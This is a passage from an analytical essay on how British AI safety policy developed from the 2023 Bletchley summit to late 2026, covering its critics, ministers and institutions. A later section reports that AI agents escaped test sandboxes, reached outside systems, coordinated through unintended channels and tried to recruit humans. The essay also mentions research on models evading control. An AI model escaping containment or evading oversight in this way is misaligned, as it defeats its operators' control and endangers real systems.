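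Sunak's government described this in the chair's summary as an agreement to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". The session's own statement is weaker. It contains plans and a "shared ambition", but no deadline, list of models or penalty for companies that refuse access. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) accurately called the agreement non-binding. Seven companies had published safety policies on 27 October, shortly before the summit, but these were also voluntary. Participants discussed putting such commitments into law and requiring developers to prove that some models were safe before release, but left both ideas for later summits.

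## The academic criticism: a narrow community and neglected present harms

The open letter to Sunak complained about the summit's guest list and its interest in existential risk. Academic critics have tried to explain how concern about extreme risks from AI became influential. Some argue that the people who study these risks vouch for one another's expertise. Others say that nobody gave them the right to decide which dangers matter most, or that their concerns take attention and money away from present harms. Each argument needs its own evidence, because showing that these experts form a closed circle would not show that they are wrong about the dangers, and a representative group could still ignore present harms such as discrimination by algorithms.

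### Do the experts vouch for one another?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety field sustains itself. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examined its online forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls their work an ethnography, a study based on close observation of a group's habits.

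Shazeda Ahmed described the research in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink. The team began with the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making body. They noticed that many newcomers had studied computing, mathematics or physics and had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. People posted research on web forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. The community also had its own donors, think tanks and polling organisations, which gave journalists and policymakers figures on how many people feared AI.

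As a criticism of government, the argument goes like this:

1. People in the field learn from the same books, forums and careers advisers, so they come to share assumptions.
2. Most of those who fund, review and reward their work share the assumptions too, so few outsiders check it.
3. Officials treat success in the field as proof of expertise.
4. Officials therefore adopt the field's assumptions without an independent check.

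Ord's estimate of the danger from AI is a British example of weak checking. His rough figure of 1 in 10 over a century appeared in his evidence to the House of Lords and in the working paper behind *Future Proof*, and Shulman and Thornley then relied mostly on his estimates in their cost-benefit analysis. An official who read all three documents might think three sources had confirmed the danger, when all of them drew on one philosopher's judgement.

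There is much less evidence that officials adopted the field's assumptions unchecked. The Cabinet Office asked engineers to review its risk assessment, and its published register never gave AI the score that Ord's estimate implied. Hogarth looked for researchers with frontier AI experience, which people gain mainly at companies rather than on forums. The guests at Bletchley also disagreed with each other. Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, described a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" among people who feared existential risk, optimists, and "securo-pragmatists", who saw AI as a practical security problem.

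Ahmed and colleagues' study cannot establish how much this community influenced British policy. Its opening example is an American undergraduate who joins a student group and then a technology company, and most of Ahmed's examples in the interview are also American. Ahmed and colleagues write that policymakers "on both sides of the Atlantic" turned to this community for solutions, and some of its main ideas came from Oxford. But forums, forecasts, papers and prizes cannot show what happened inside a Whitehall department. Even in the United States, the effect on policy is disputed. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw signs of the community's political relevance in a group of senators' plan for AI, but considered its impact uncertain.

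The field's distance from universities has a partly innocent explanation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that academics could once afford to train a language model, but that the breakthroughs behind GPT came from OpenAI. The article still suggests that researchers who built their own institutions may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. Ahmed says the community uses think tanks and philanthropies as their designers intended, rather than corrupting them, and that its success shows how fragile such institutions already were.

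The critics also worked within a small circle. Ahmed and colleagues published their study in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the editors explained that they had collected papers about power that had struggled to find a publisher, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had discouraged the authors from criticising the computing community. That may well be true, but AI safety researchers could defend their forums in much the same way. In either case, review by friends is not enough reason to dismiss a claim without checking it.

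*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code that would make such checks easier. Researchers would have to share their materials, document their methods and disclose the results of red-team exercises. This would help an official judge a test of an AI model, but it would do little for an estimate like Ord's, which isn't based on an experiment that others could repeat.

The field may have had more influence by shaping what "AI safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a simple definition, under which research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It also gives evidence that people in the AI safety community often speak and act in ways that conflict with this definition. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found a much wider range of safety research than the public debate suggests, including decades of engineering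 work on robust and reliable systems.

British ministers used "AI safety" narrowly when they called the Bletchley event an AI Safety Summit and focused it on misuse and loss of control. Under the broader definition, bias is also a safety problem, as Clifford later told MPs. The name made a political choice about priorities look like a technical description, although the scope paper openly excluded other harms.

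### Who decides what counts as an existential risk?

Cremer and Kemp's objection would stand even if every expert were competent. They argue that the dominant approach does not define existential risk as human extinction. It defines it as the loss of a very large amount of value, and its idea of value depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions. (Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on total wellbeing, and transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings.)

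On the techno-utopian view, a disaster that left a billion people living comfortably as farmers, with no prospect of regaining advanced technology, could be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost most of its potential. Many other people would call it a terrible event that humanity survived, and a government could not determine by measurement which view is right.

Cremer and Kemp also claim that most people do not share the values behind the techno-utopian approach. If so, a small group is ranking dangers by its own values while claiming to speak for humanity. They call this undemocratic and add that the approach suits elites who are contributing to the risks. They want the field to accommodate a range of values.

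*Future Proof* used a definition of the kind the critics object to, but British officials could follow its advice without accepting that definition, and neither the Lords committee nor the Bletchley Declaration adopted it. The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of subjects, because Ord's low ranking of nuclear war depends on giving great weight to the distant future.

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit approach partly answers this criticism because it uses the public's values to determine how much safety is worth, but somebody still has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

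A defender of the field can also argue that majorities are bad at noticing neglected dangers. Before 2020 few voters were demanding better plans for a new coronavirus, and ministers would have done well to listen to the minority who were. Cremer and Kemp's argument can still hold, because discovering a risk is different from deciding what a country should give up to reduce it. Researchers need no mandate to study engineered pandemics, and the case for consulting the public begins when their research is used to argue for spending public money or restricting people's freedom.

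### The ideology behind artificial general intelligence

Gebru and Torres (2024) published a harsher criticism, *The TESCREAL bundle*, in the same special issue of *First Monday*. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, and Émile Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement the paper attacks. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres treat these as one bundle of overlapping ideologies, and followers of most of them expect technology to transform humanity.

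Torres told Hendrix that profit explains why Google and Microsoft have put billions into AI, but not why anyone founded a company to build artificial general intelligence in the first place. According to Torres, the founders of the leading companies took that goal from these ideologies, which teach that superintelligent machines will bring either utopia or, by default, human extinction. In the paper, Gebru and Torres trace the ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that its discriminatory attitudes persist in them. They urge developers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

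The best British evidence for this account comes from DeepMind, a London company. Torres says two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had a long history in the movement before they started the company. Hassabis had access to Sunak in the months before the summit, so these ideas may have reached Downing Street through DeepMind as well as think tanks.

However, the bundle includes people who want opposite policies. Hogarth wanted to slow down the race that the companies Torres describes are running. An adviser who had read Bostrom might want the government to speed up AI or to restrain it. An idea's history also doesn't determine whether it is true. If an AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the danger would be the same whatever the model's developers believed about colonising space.

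Some left-wing transhumanists have replied that the critics offer no comparably attractive vision of the future. Torres told Hendrix there was "maybe something to that". Burrell refused to offer a rival vision. She preferred modest tools for particular problems, such as diagnosing a disease, because people have a better chance of understanding and controlling such tools.

The point about testing is more useful to British officials than the history of eugenics, and doesn't depend on it. The Taskforce tested general-purpose models for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Such tests can give clear answers, but a model could pass all of them and still cause harm in a use that nobody had thought to examine. That problem is much smaller for a program that only reads X-rays.

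### What researchers have found about British AI policy

In the peer-reviewed paper *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) analysed how the release of powerful generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 affected policy. Cheung found that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis, which people described as a threat to humanity. Cheung treats setting the agenda for digital policy as a distinct kind of power, over which people and interests compete.

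This supports part of the network claim, because it shows that how the problem was described mattered to policy. It does not show that longtermist organisations supplied the description. A researcher can establish from policy documents that officials' language and priorities changed, but would need minutes, emails or interviews with the people who wrote the drafts to learn who changed them.

In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane compared the Bletchley summit with the G7's Hiroshima process and the OECD's reports on generative AI. She judged all three by the standard of "responsible innovation", under which governments should steer technology towards social purposes and involve the public in choosing them. She found that they treated governance mostly as risk management, largely neglected the purpose of innovation and gave the public a limited role. She called this narrow, technocratic approach a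 "governance fix".

Ulnicane's findings support the complaint about democratic legitimacy but weaken the network claim. A group of British think tanks and donors is a poor explanation for the summit's faults if the G7 and the OECD had the same ones. The European University Institute's *Frontier AI power and the public interest* also groups Bletchley with the Hiroshima process. According to the paper, the officials behind both presented frontier AI as a historic turning point for humankind.

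Powell and McKelvey based *AI policymaking as drama* on their own experience of taking part in AI policymaking in Britain and Canada. They acknowledge that consultations give researchers a chance to contribute, but argue that hype and the idea that AI is inevitable come to dominate the process. Their evidence is personal reflection, so it can't show how often this happens. But it does suggest a limit to the government's defence that it held 24 consultation events before the summit, since participants can attend an event and still have no say over the question being discussed.

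### Do extreme risks distract from present harms?

Ministers have limited time, money and space in Parliament's timetable. Critics who make the distraction argument claim that extreme risks took a large share of these in 2023, and that present harms would otherwise have received it. Sunak's summit is enough to show that extreme risks took up a lot of ministers' time. The claim about present harms is much harder to support, because ministers could have spent the same time and money on something else.

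In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the literature on existential risk from AI and concluded that its tendency to speculate hinders the regulation of existing harms. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people and institutions use AI, since any future AI will develop from those conditions.

AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group that investigates automated decisions, takes a similar view, but Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, that they take long-term risks seriously. They object to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus of the debate. They also accept that future people matter, and think that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory help each other.

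They argue that this cooperation breaks down when people compare the two by multiplying probabilities by enormous numbers of future lives. On the estimate that the Earth's destruction would take about 10<sup>17</sup> lives, a policy that lowered the chance of it by one in a billion would be worth:

10<sup>17</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million lives

That is more than a hundred times the deaths in the national register's pandemic scenario. No campaign against unfair dismissal could match that number, even if the one-in-a-billion figure were little better than a guess. Loi and colleagues object that such sums look neutral but leave out rights and dignity, which nobody can count in the same way. They also suspect that forecasters favour dangers with simple causes. Human rights abuses might weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a global threat,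 and Loi and colleagues consider this route to collapse about as plausible as AI that doesn't share human values.

These are good objections to the version of longtermism that the critics define, in which effects on the far future should dominate every decision. They apply much less to the advice that British officials received. *Future Proof* did not use calculations of this kind, and some of its proposals, such as research on fairness and privacy, would have helped with present harms. Loi and colleagues' British example is the Alignment Project, a research fund backed by the government's AI Security Institute, businesses and philanthropists. Its existence shows that the state supports long-term safety research, but not that this support took money from work on present harms.

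Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about catastrophe make the public care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. The researchers compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

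People who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich statement that "the public discourse shouldn't be 'either-or'."

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary by a writer who takes existential risk seriously, welcomed the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The writer pointed out that Hoes had referred to such fears as "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had probably ran against this result. But the experiments tested only one form of the claim. A participant can worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but a minister or civil servant who spends an afternoon preparing for a summit cannot spend it on a bill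 about automated dismissals. Participants also read only a few headlines, which is a much weaker influence than months of news coverage.

The experiments do rule out one way distraction could happen, in which voters lose interest in present harms and politicians follow them. They also support Cremer and Kemp's criticism. If most people worry more about bias and misinformation than about extinction, the summit's original scope did not match the public's priorities, whether or not it changed them.

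Government spending gives the distraction argument some support. Ministers gave the Taskforce £100 million, but in February 2024 they announced only £10 million to help regulators prepare for AI. The comparison is rough, because regulators also had their own budgets and the Taskforce did some work on social harms. More importantly, the Taskforce's shift to safety replaced a plan to promote AI, and there is no sign that the money would otherwise have gone to people treated unfairly by algorithms.

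The department's advisory boards are a better example of possible displacement. By autumn 2023, the department had a new board for frontier AI but no longer had the one that advised it on how public services use algorithms.

The history of legislation gives the distraction argument less support. In March 2023, before the Taskforce turned to safety, a government white paper had already rejected a new AI law and asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes early official work on bias and then the 2023 shift towards safety. When it appeared in July 2025, Parliament had not passed a law on frontier AI either. The government had responded to extreme risks with a summit and a research institute, but developers had no legal duties specific to those risks.

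Parliament did legislate on some present harms. The Online Safety Act, which covers illegal online content whether or not AI produced it, became law on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened. Officials had been working on it for years, so the summit neither caused nor prevented it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent. It also loosened restrictions on software making important decisions about people without human involvement, which was nearly the opposite of what the open letter's signatories wanted. Ministers promoted the act as a way to help the economy grow, an argument that did not depend on the risk of human extinction.

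## Other explanations for the UK's focus on frontier AI, tested against later events

The Labour ministers who promoted the Data (Use and Access) Act inherited a frontier AI policy from Sunak's government. The parts they kept and dropped are evidence of why Britain adopted it.

The network claim is hard to test if any grant or friendship counts as evidence for it. A more testable version is that people and organisations tied to effective-altruist donors persuaded ministers in spring 2023 to put misuse and loss of control ahead of other AI risks, and that ministers would not have done so without them. If so, the advice must have reached ministers before mid-June, when the Taskforce's turn to safety became public. Official interest in loss of control should also have risen and fallen with these people's access to ministers.

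### What else could explain the choices of 2023

AI companies had the best-documented access. On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Chloe Smith, who was standing in as technology secretary, joined them, according to the official record, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The joint statement, quoted in The National (2023), listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak announced the summit two weeks later. On 12 June he appeared on stage at London Tech Week with Hassabis, whom The National described as a government adviser on AI.

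No comparable record shows a longtermist organisation meeting Sunak that spring, but think tanks mostly brief officials, and those meetings are harder to trace. The joint statement also does not show whether Sunak or the executives raised existential threats first.

Leading scientists also warned that AI could cause human extinction. On 30 May Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in machine learning, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Hassabis and the heads of other leading laboratories signed it too. The government cited the statement when it announced the summit, but the statement cannot explain why existential threats came up in Downing Street six days earlier. It was also not fully independent of the network, because the Center for AI Safety, later a Taskforce partner, organised it. Still, Hinton and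 Bengio had made their reputations long before effective-altruist donors took an interest in AI.

Sunak had his own reasons for focusing on frontier AI. On 26 May he discussed Britain's ambition to be a science and technology superpower with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company (*PM meeting with Sundar Pichai*, 2023). In October Milligan and Deutsch reported that Sunak was pushing other countries to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm". A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and said that a speech about its opportunities would have been the easy one to give. He may also have wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit. That is more of an inference, but a summit that both the US and China would attend was an obvious way to get one.

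The security services had a direct interest in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and three security officials sat on the Taskforce's board. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's founding paper for the Taskforce's successor, argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because the tests required very sensitive knowledge. It put "AI safety and security" within the institute's scope.

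These explanations lead to different expectations about what would happen when ministers and advisers changed:

| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| The network | Interest in loss of control follows the network's access to ministers |
| Company lobbying | Companies keep their access to No 10, and their duties stay voluntary |
| Scientists' warnings | Concern follows the evidence, whichever party governs |
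| Sunak's personal interest | AI safety becomes less prominent after July 2024 |
| A post-Brexit role | Britain keeps trying to host and broker international agreements |
| The security services | Work on cyber and biological misuse grows, while other subjects shrink |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Almost all of them predict more concern about loss of control from the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems, so the two years between the 2024 election and those incidents are the better test.

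### Labour's first two years

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In office, it talked mainly about growth. In the *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, the technology secretary, Kyle, presented AI as a way to "grow the economy" and rebuild public services. Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise Bletchley and now advised Keir Starmer, wrote the plan. His role in writing a plan for faster AI adoption fits poorly with the idea that he belonged to a network with a fixed agenda of catastrophic risk.

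On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Chi Onwurah's committee, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias, which had been within its remit in 2023, or on freedom of speech. He left both to other programmes. Kyle also set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI.

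Ian Hogarth, still the chair, said the institute had focused on security "from the start", according to Security Matters. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treated the change as a turn towards defence, and warned that frontier models had cyber weaknesses that could threaten national security. Later that year the UK institute hired Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, as interim director. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* called the appointment a step towards security and defence and "away from safety".

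All of this fits the security explanation well, except for the continued attention to risks from AI systems themselves. Kyle ended his letter by citing the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, on the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse. The AI Security Institute continued to study whether AI systems could copy themselves, evade control or behave in ways their developers did not intend. If intelligence officials worried only about hostile states and criminals, they would have had little reason to keep this work. It may have survived because scientists thought it important, or because the institute already employed people who had joined to do it.

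The AI bill did not appear. In March 2025 the minister Feryal Clark still promised legislation on the most powerful models, with a consultation "in due course". In July, when an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use". This puts the main duties on organisations that use AI in, say, banking or medicine, rather than on the companies that build the models. Kanishka Narayan, a later AI minister, gave much the same answer in April 2026. When an MP asked in the House of Commons a month later, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?", the minister talked instead about how much of the growth plan the government had delivered.

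The delay to the bill is consistent with company lobbying, but a government that wanted investment might have delayed it without any lobbying. The delay fits poorly with the network claim, because organisations that feared loss of control of AI had the most to gain from legal duties on developers. Britain's institute could test models only if companies agreed.

Government spending also reflected the shift in priorities. By mid-2026 the institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware, about 24 times the institute's annual budget, though spread over several years.

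The international summits moved in the same direction. France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit a year later, both without "safety" in the title. But the hosts chose these themes, so they are poor evidence about advice to British ministers. Britain's conduct in Paris is more informative. Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the final declaration, and a spokesperson said the text did not do enough on national security. On that subject, Starmer's government was close to the scope Sunak originally set for Bletchley.

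By the spring of 2026, AI safety had lost the prominence that Sunak gave it, and security work had grown. The explanation based on Sunak's personal interest accounts for the loss of prominence, and the security explanation accounts for most of the growth in security work. Neither explains why the institute continued to research loss of control.

### Jade Leung as a test case

Jade Leung's career allows a closer test of the network claim. She had contributed to *Future Proof*, sat on the board of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and, according to BusinessCloud, co-founded GovAI. In August 2025 she replaced Clifford as Starmer's AI adviser while remaining the institute's chief technology officer (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Nobody with such strong ties to the longtermist organisations had held such a senior post in No 10 before.

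If access were enough to set the agenda, loss of control should have become more prominent over the following months. There is little public sign that it did. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office would not say whether the next national risk register would include it, and ministers were still giving the "point of use" answer in April. The policy changed only after the incidents that summer. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. The government made its strongest statements on loss of control in the two months after that.

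She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce. She may also have protected the institute's budget or research in ways that were never made public. But Narayan's tribute to her covered the institute, an AI agreement with Ukraine and the creation of AI Growth Zones, so a large part of her work in No 10 served Labour's economic plans.

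### The incidents of summer 2026 and the ministerial statement of 7 September

By September 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister, and the government had abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, described incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported over the summer. In each case people had given an AI agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. Agents then did things their operators had not intended:

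- One exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment.
- Some reached real systems outside the test.
- In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels that nobody had meant to create.
- Some tried to get real people to act for them.

The institute had also found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would grow about twelvefold in 18 months, and the newest models were ahead of the trend.

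Narayan noted that all the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some environments were misconfigured, and some models had been told they were in a simulation. He said that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

These events come close to loss of control but don't fully match it, because people could still stop the agents when they acted in ways their operators did not intend. The institute, for example, detected its own incident and halted the work. The events are much better evidence than ministers had in 2023, when the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control found that existing models posed no existential risk.

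In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), 420 scientists wrote that the incidents could be seen as proof of the need for alignment research or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They wanted action on both, including a rule of thumb that developers should at first keep models with strong hacking skills off the internet. The first reading supports the people who warned about loss of control in 2023, while the second supports the security services, whose advice on containing AI agents mostly extended ordinary good practice.

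The institute's own incident is uncomfortable for everyone who built the organisation. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, but its controls were too weak to contain them. Hogarth had recruited mainly for frontier AI experience, and an organisation with plenty of that experience can still be weak on the routine security of its own tests.

At Labour's conference on 28 September, a reporter asked Narayan about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could cause human extinction. He took the warning seriously but said he was "much more focused" on cyberattacks, and also worried about biochemical risk and models exceeding their instructions. He said the "logical loops" needed to turn these into an existential question were "quite significant and severe" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Five days later, Geoffrey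 Irving, whom the institute had listed as its chief scientist earlier that year, publicly put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). The minister had evidently not taken his views on extinction from the institute's best-known researcher.

### From the October measures to the November letter

On 12 October the government announced measures that explicitly addressed loss of control. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would explore whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. They would also look at how organisations could report near misses, as airlines do, and how the state should respond to AI-agent incidents,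 which might spread faster than other emergencies. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks.

Most of this was a list of things to consider. The government still had to work out the detail with MPs, experts and the operators of essential services, and the announcement did not oblige developers to withhold any model. But the government had moved the subject from a departmental risk register into work on a bill. In his speech that day, Narayan called a major attack like a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

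The institute went further in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, signed by its director, Henry de Zoete, and its chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read out two passages from it to a committee of senior MPs the next day. In the first, they wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without people, known as recursive self-improvement. In the second, they said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it.

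Burnham was less cautious. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He proposed four international guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He hoped the G20 would agree a "Manchester Compact" on these lines during Britain's presidency in 2027, and he set up and chaired a cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services.

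Burnham had reasons besides the letter. Four days before the hearing, a cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. Burnham told the MPs that AI tools had enabled the attack, though *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) describes other government statements as more guarded. He also told them that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, had just warned in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

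MPs had also been pressing for action. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who questioned Burnham at the hearing, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He pointed out that his committee's report had set out many of the same principles a fortnight earlier. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the report is public and came first.

Britain still wanted to act as a broker after Sunak left office. Burnham spoke of the country's "convening role" and credited Sunak with creating the institute. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) endorsed the aim of global guardrails against loss of control, but warned that Britain needed the United States and China to take part. By then, a foreign policy institute with no particular attachment to longtermism was using the phrase "loss of control", which had once been confined to AI safety researchers.

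### Companies under three prime ministers

Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November 2026 and announced his guardrails two days later, with a call to Altman planned. Sunak had likewise met all three men in May 2023, before he announced Bletchley. Burnham told MPs that some people in the laboratories had themselves said that "intervention is needed".

Company access to No 10 is therefore one of the most stable features of the period, and the strongest evidence for the lobbying explanation. It does not show that the companies got what they wanted, partly because their aims had changed. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in AI capabilities and acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture when it supported regulation. A slowdown could shelter the leading companies from competitors, but it could also cost them a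 great deal of money. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advised governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

The companies also had leverage over the institute because they could refuse access to the scientists assessing them. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it published its findings within a week. By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In October the government announced that testing of the latest models was under way, after work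 with developers and the US government. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

### The people who stayed

Several people from 2023 were still influential three years later:

| Person | Role in 2023 | Later roles |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the Taskforce | Still the institute's chair in mid-2026 |
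| Yoshua Bengio | Taskforce advisory board | Still on the institute's board in mid-2026 |
| Jade Leung | Joined the Taskforce in October | Chief technology officer, prime minister's adviser, then vice-chair |
| Ollie Ilott | Director of the Taskforce | Interim head of AI policy in the department, 2025 |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board; summit organiser | Author of Labour's AI plan; Starmer's adviser until July 2025; joined Anthropic in 2026 |
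| Henry de Zoete | Sunak's AI adviser | Left in July 2024; returned in March 2026; institute director from August |

De Zoete led Britain's AI strategy under Sunak, including the Bletchley summit and the creation of the institute, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He therefore signed the 2026 letter as head of an organisation he had helped to found.

Henry de Zoete's known connections are mainly to Conservative politics and business. He advised Michael Gove at the education department, was digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, sold a company that switched people's energy suppliers, and invested in more than a hundred start-ups. In *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, Trendall (2026) asked whether the department had advertised the part-time post he returned to in March 2026, or considered anyone else. The department said only that it had followed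 the civil service's recruitment rules. This is a fair complaint about a small circle of trusted people, but that circle is not longtermist. The institute continued without him while he was out of government, and he spent much of that time at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

Burnikell had spent a decade in government departments, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), which reported both men's appointments to the institute. Neither signatory of the letter appears in the 2023 investigations into effective-altruist money.

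### How much continuity proves

Supporters of the network claim can answer that the network no longer needed to hold every post because it had already helped build the institution. In 2023 the department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience. Three years later ministers had a large team that could tell them how well a model hacked or whether it evaded control. They had no team of similar size and standing measuring how often software unfairly dismissed people or refused them a loan, and Kyle had told the institute not to focus on bias. Ministers will act more on dangers that their own scientists measure every month.

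This is the most persuasive version of the network claim for the years after 2023, and it doesn't depend on secret influence. However, the institute measured loss of control throughout 2024 and 2025, and ministers did little about it until agents broke into real systems. Having the institute in place allowed ministers to respond quickly, but they wanted to do so because of the incidents and the cyberattacks.

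Outsiders can check the institute's warnings more easily on some subjects than on others. The National Cyber Security Centre and the 420 scientists came from different backgrounds and reached similar conclusions about containing AI agents. Burnham relied on the institute and the heads of the companies for his view of recursive self-improvement, and they had much of the relevant evidence. Byrne complained at the hearing that Anthropic had redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe.

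The incidents also do not show whether Sunak's government made its decisions fairly. A closed group can give a correct warning, so the TUC would have had the same grievance about the Bletchley guest list even if all the AI safety researchers' predictions had come true. The Manchester Compact raises the same question. The institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has promised that the public will hear about the risks. His announcement gave governments, developers and independent experts a part in managing those risks, but did not mention trade unions or campaign groups.
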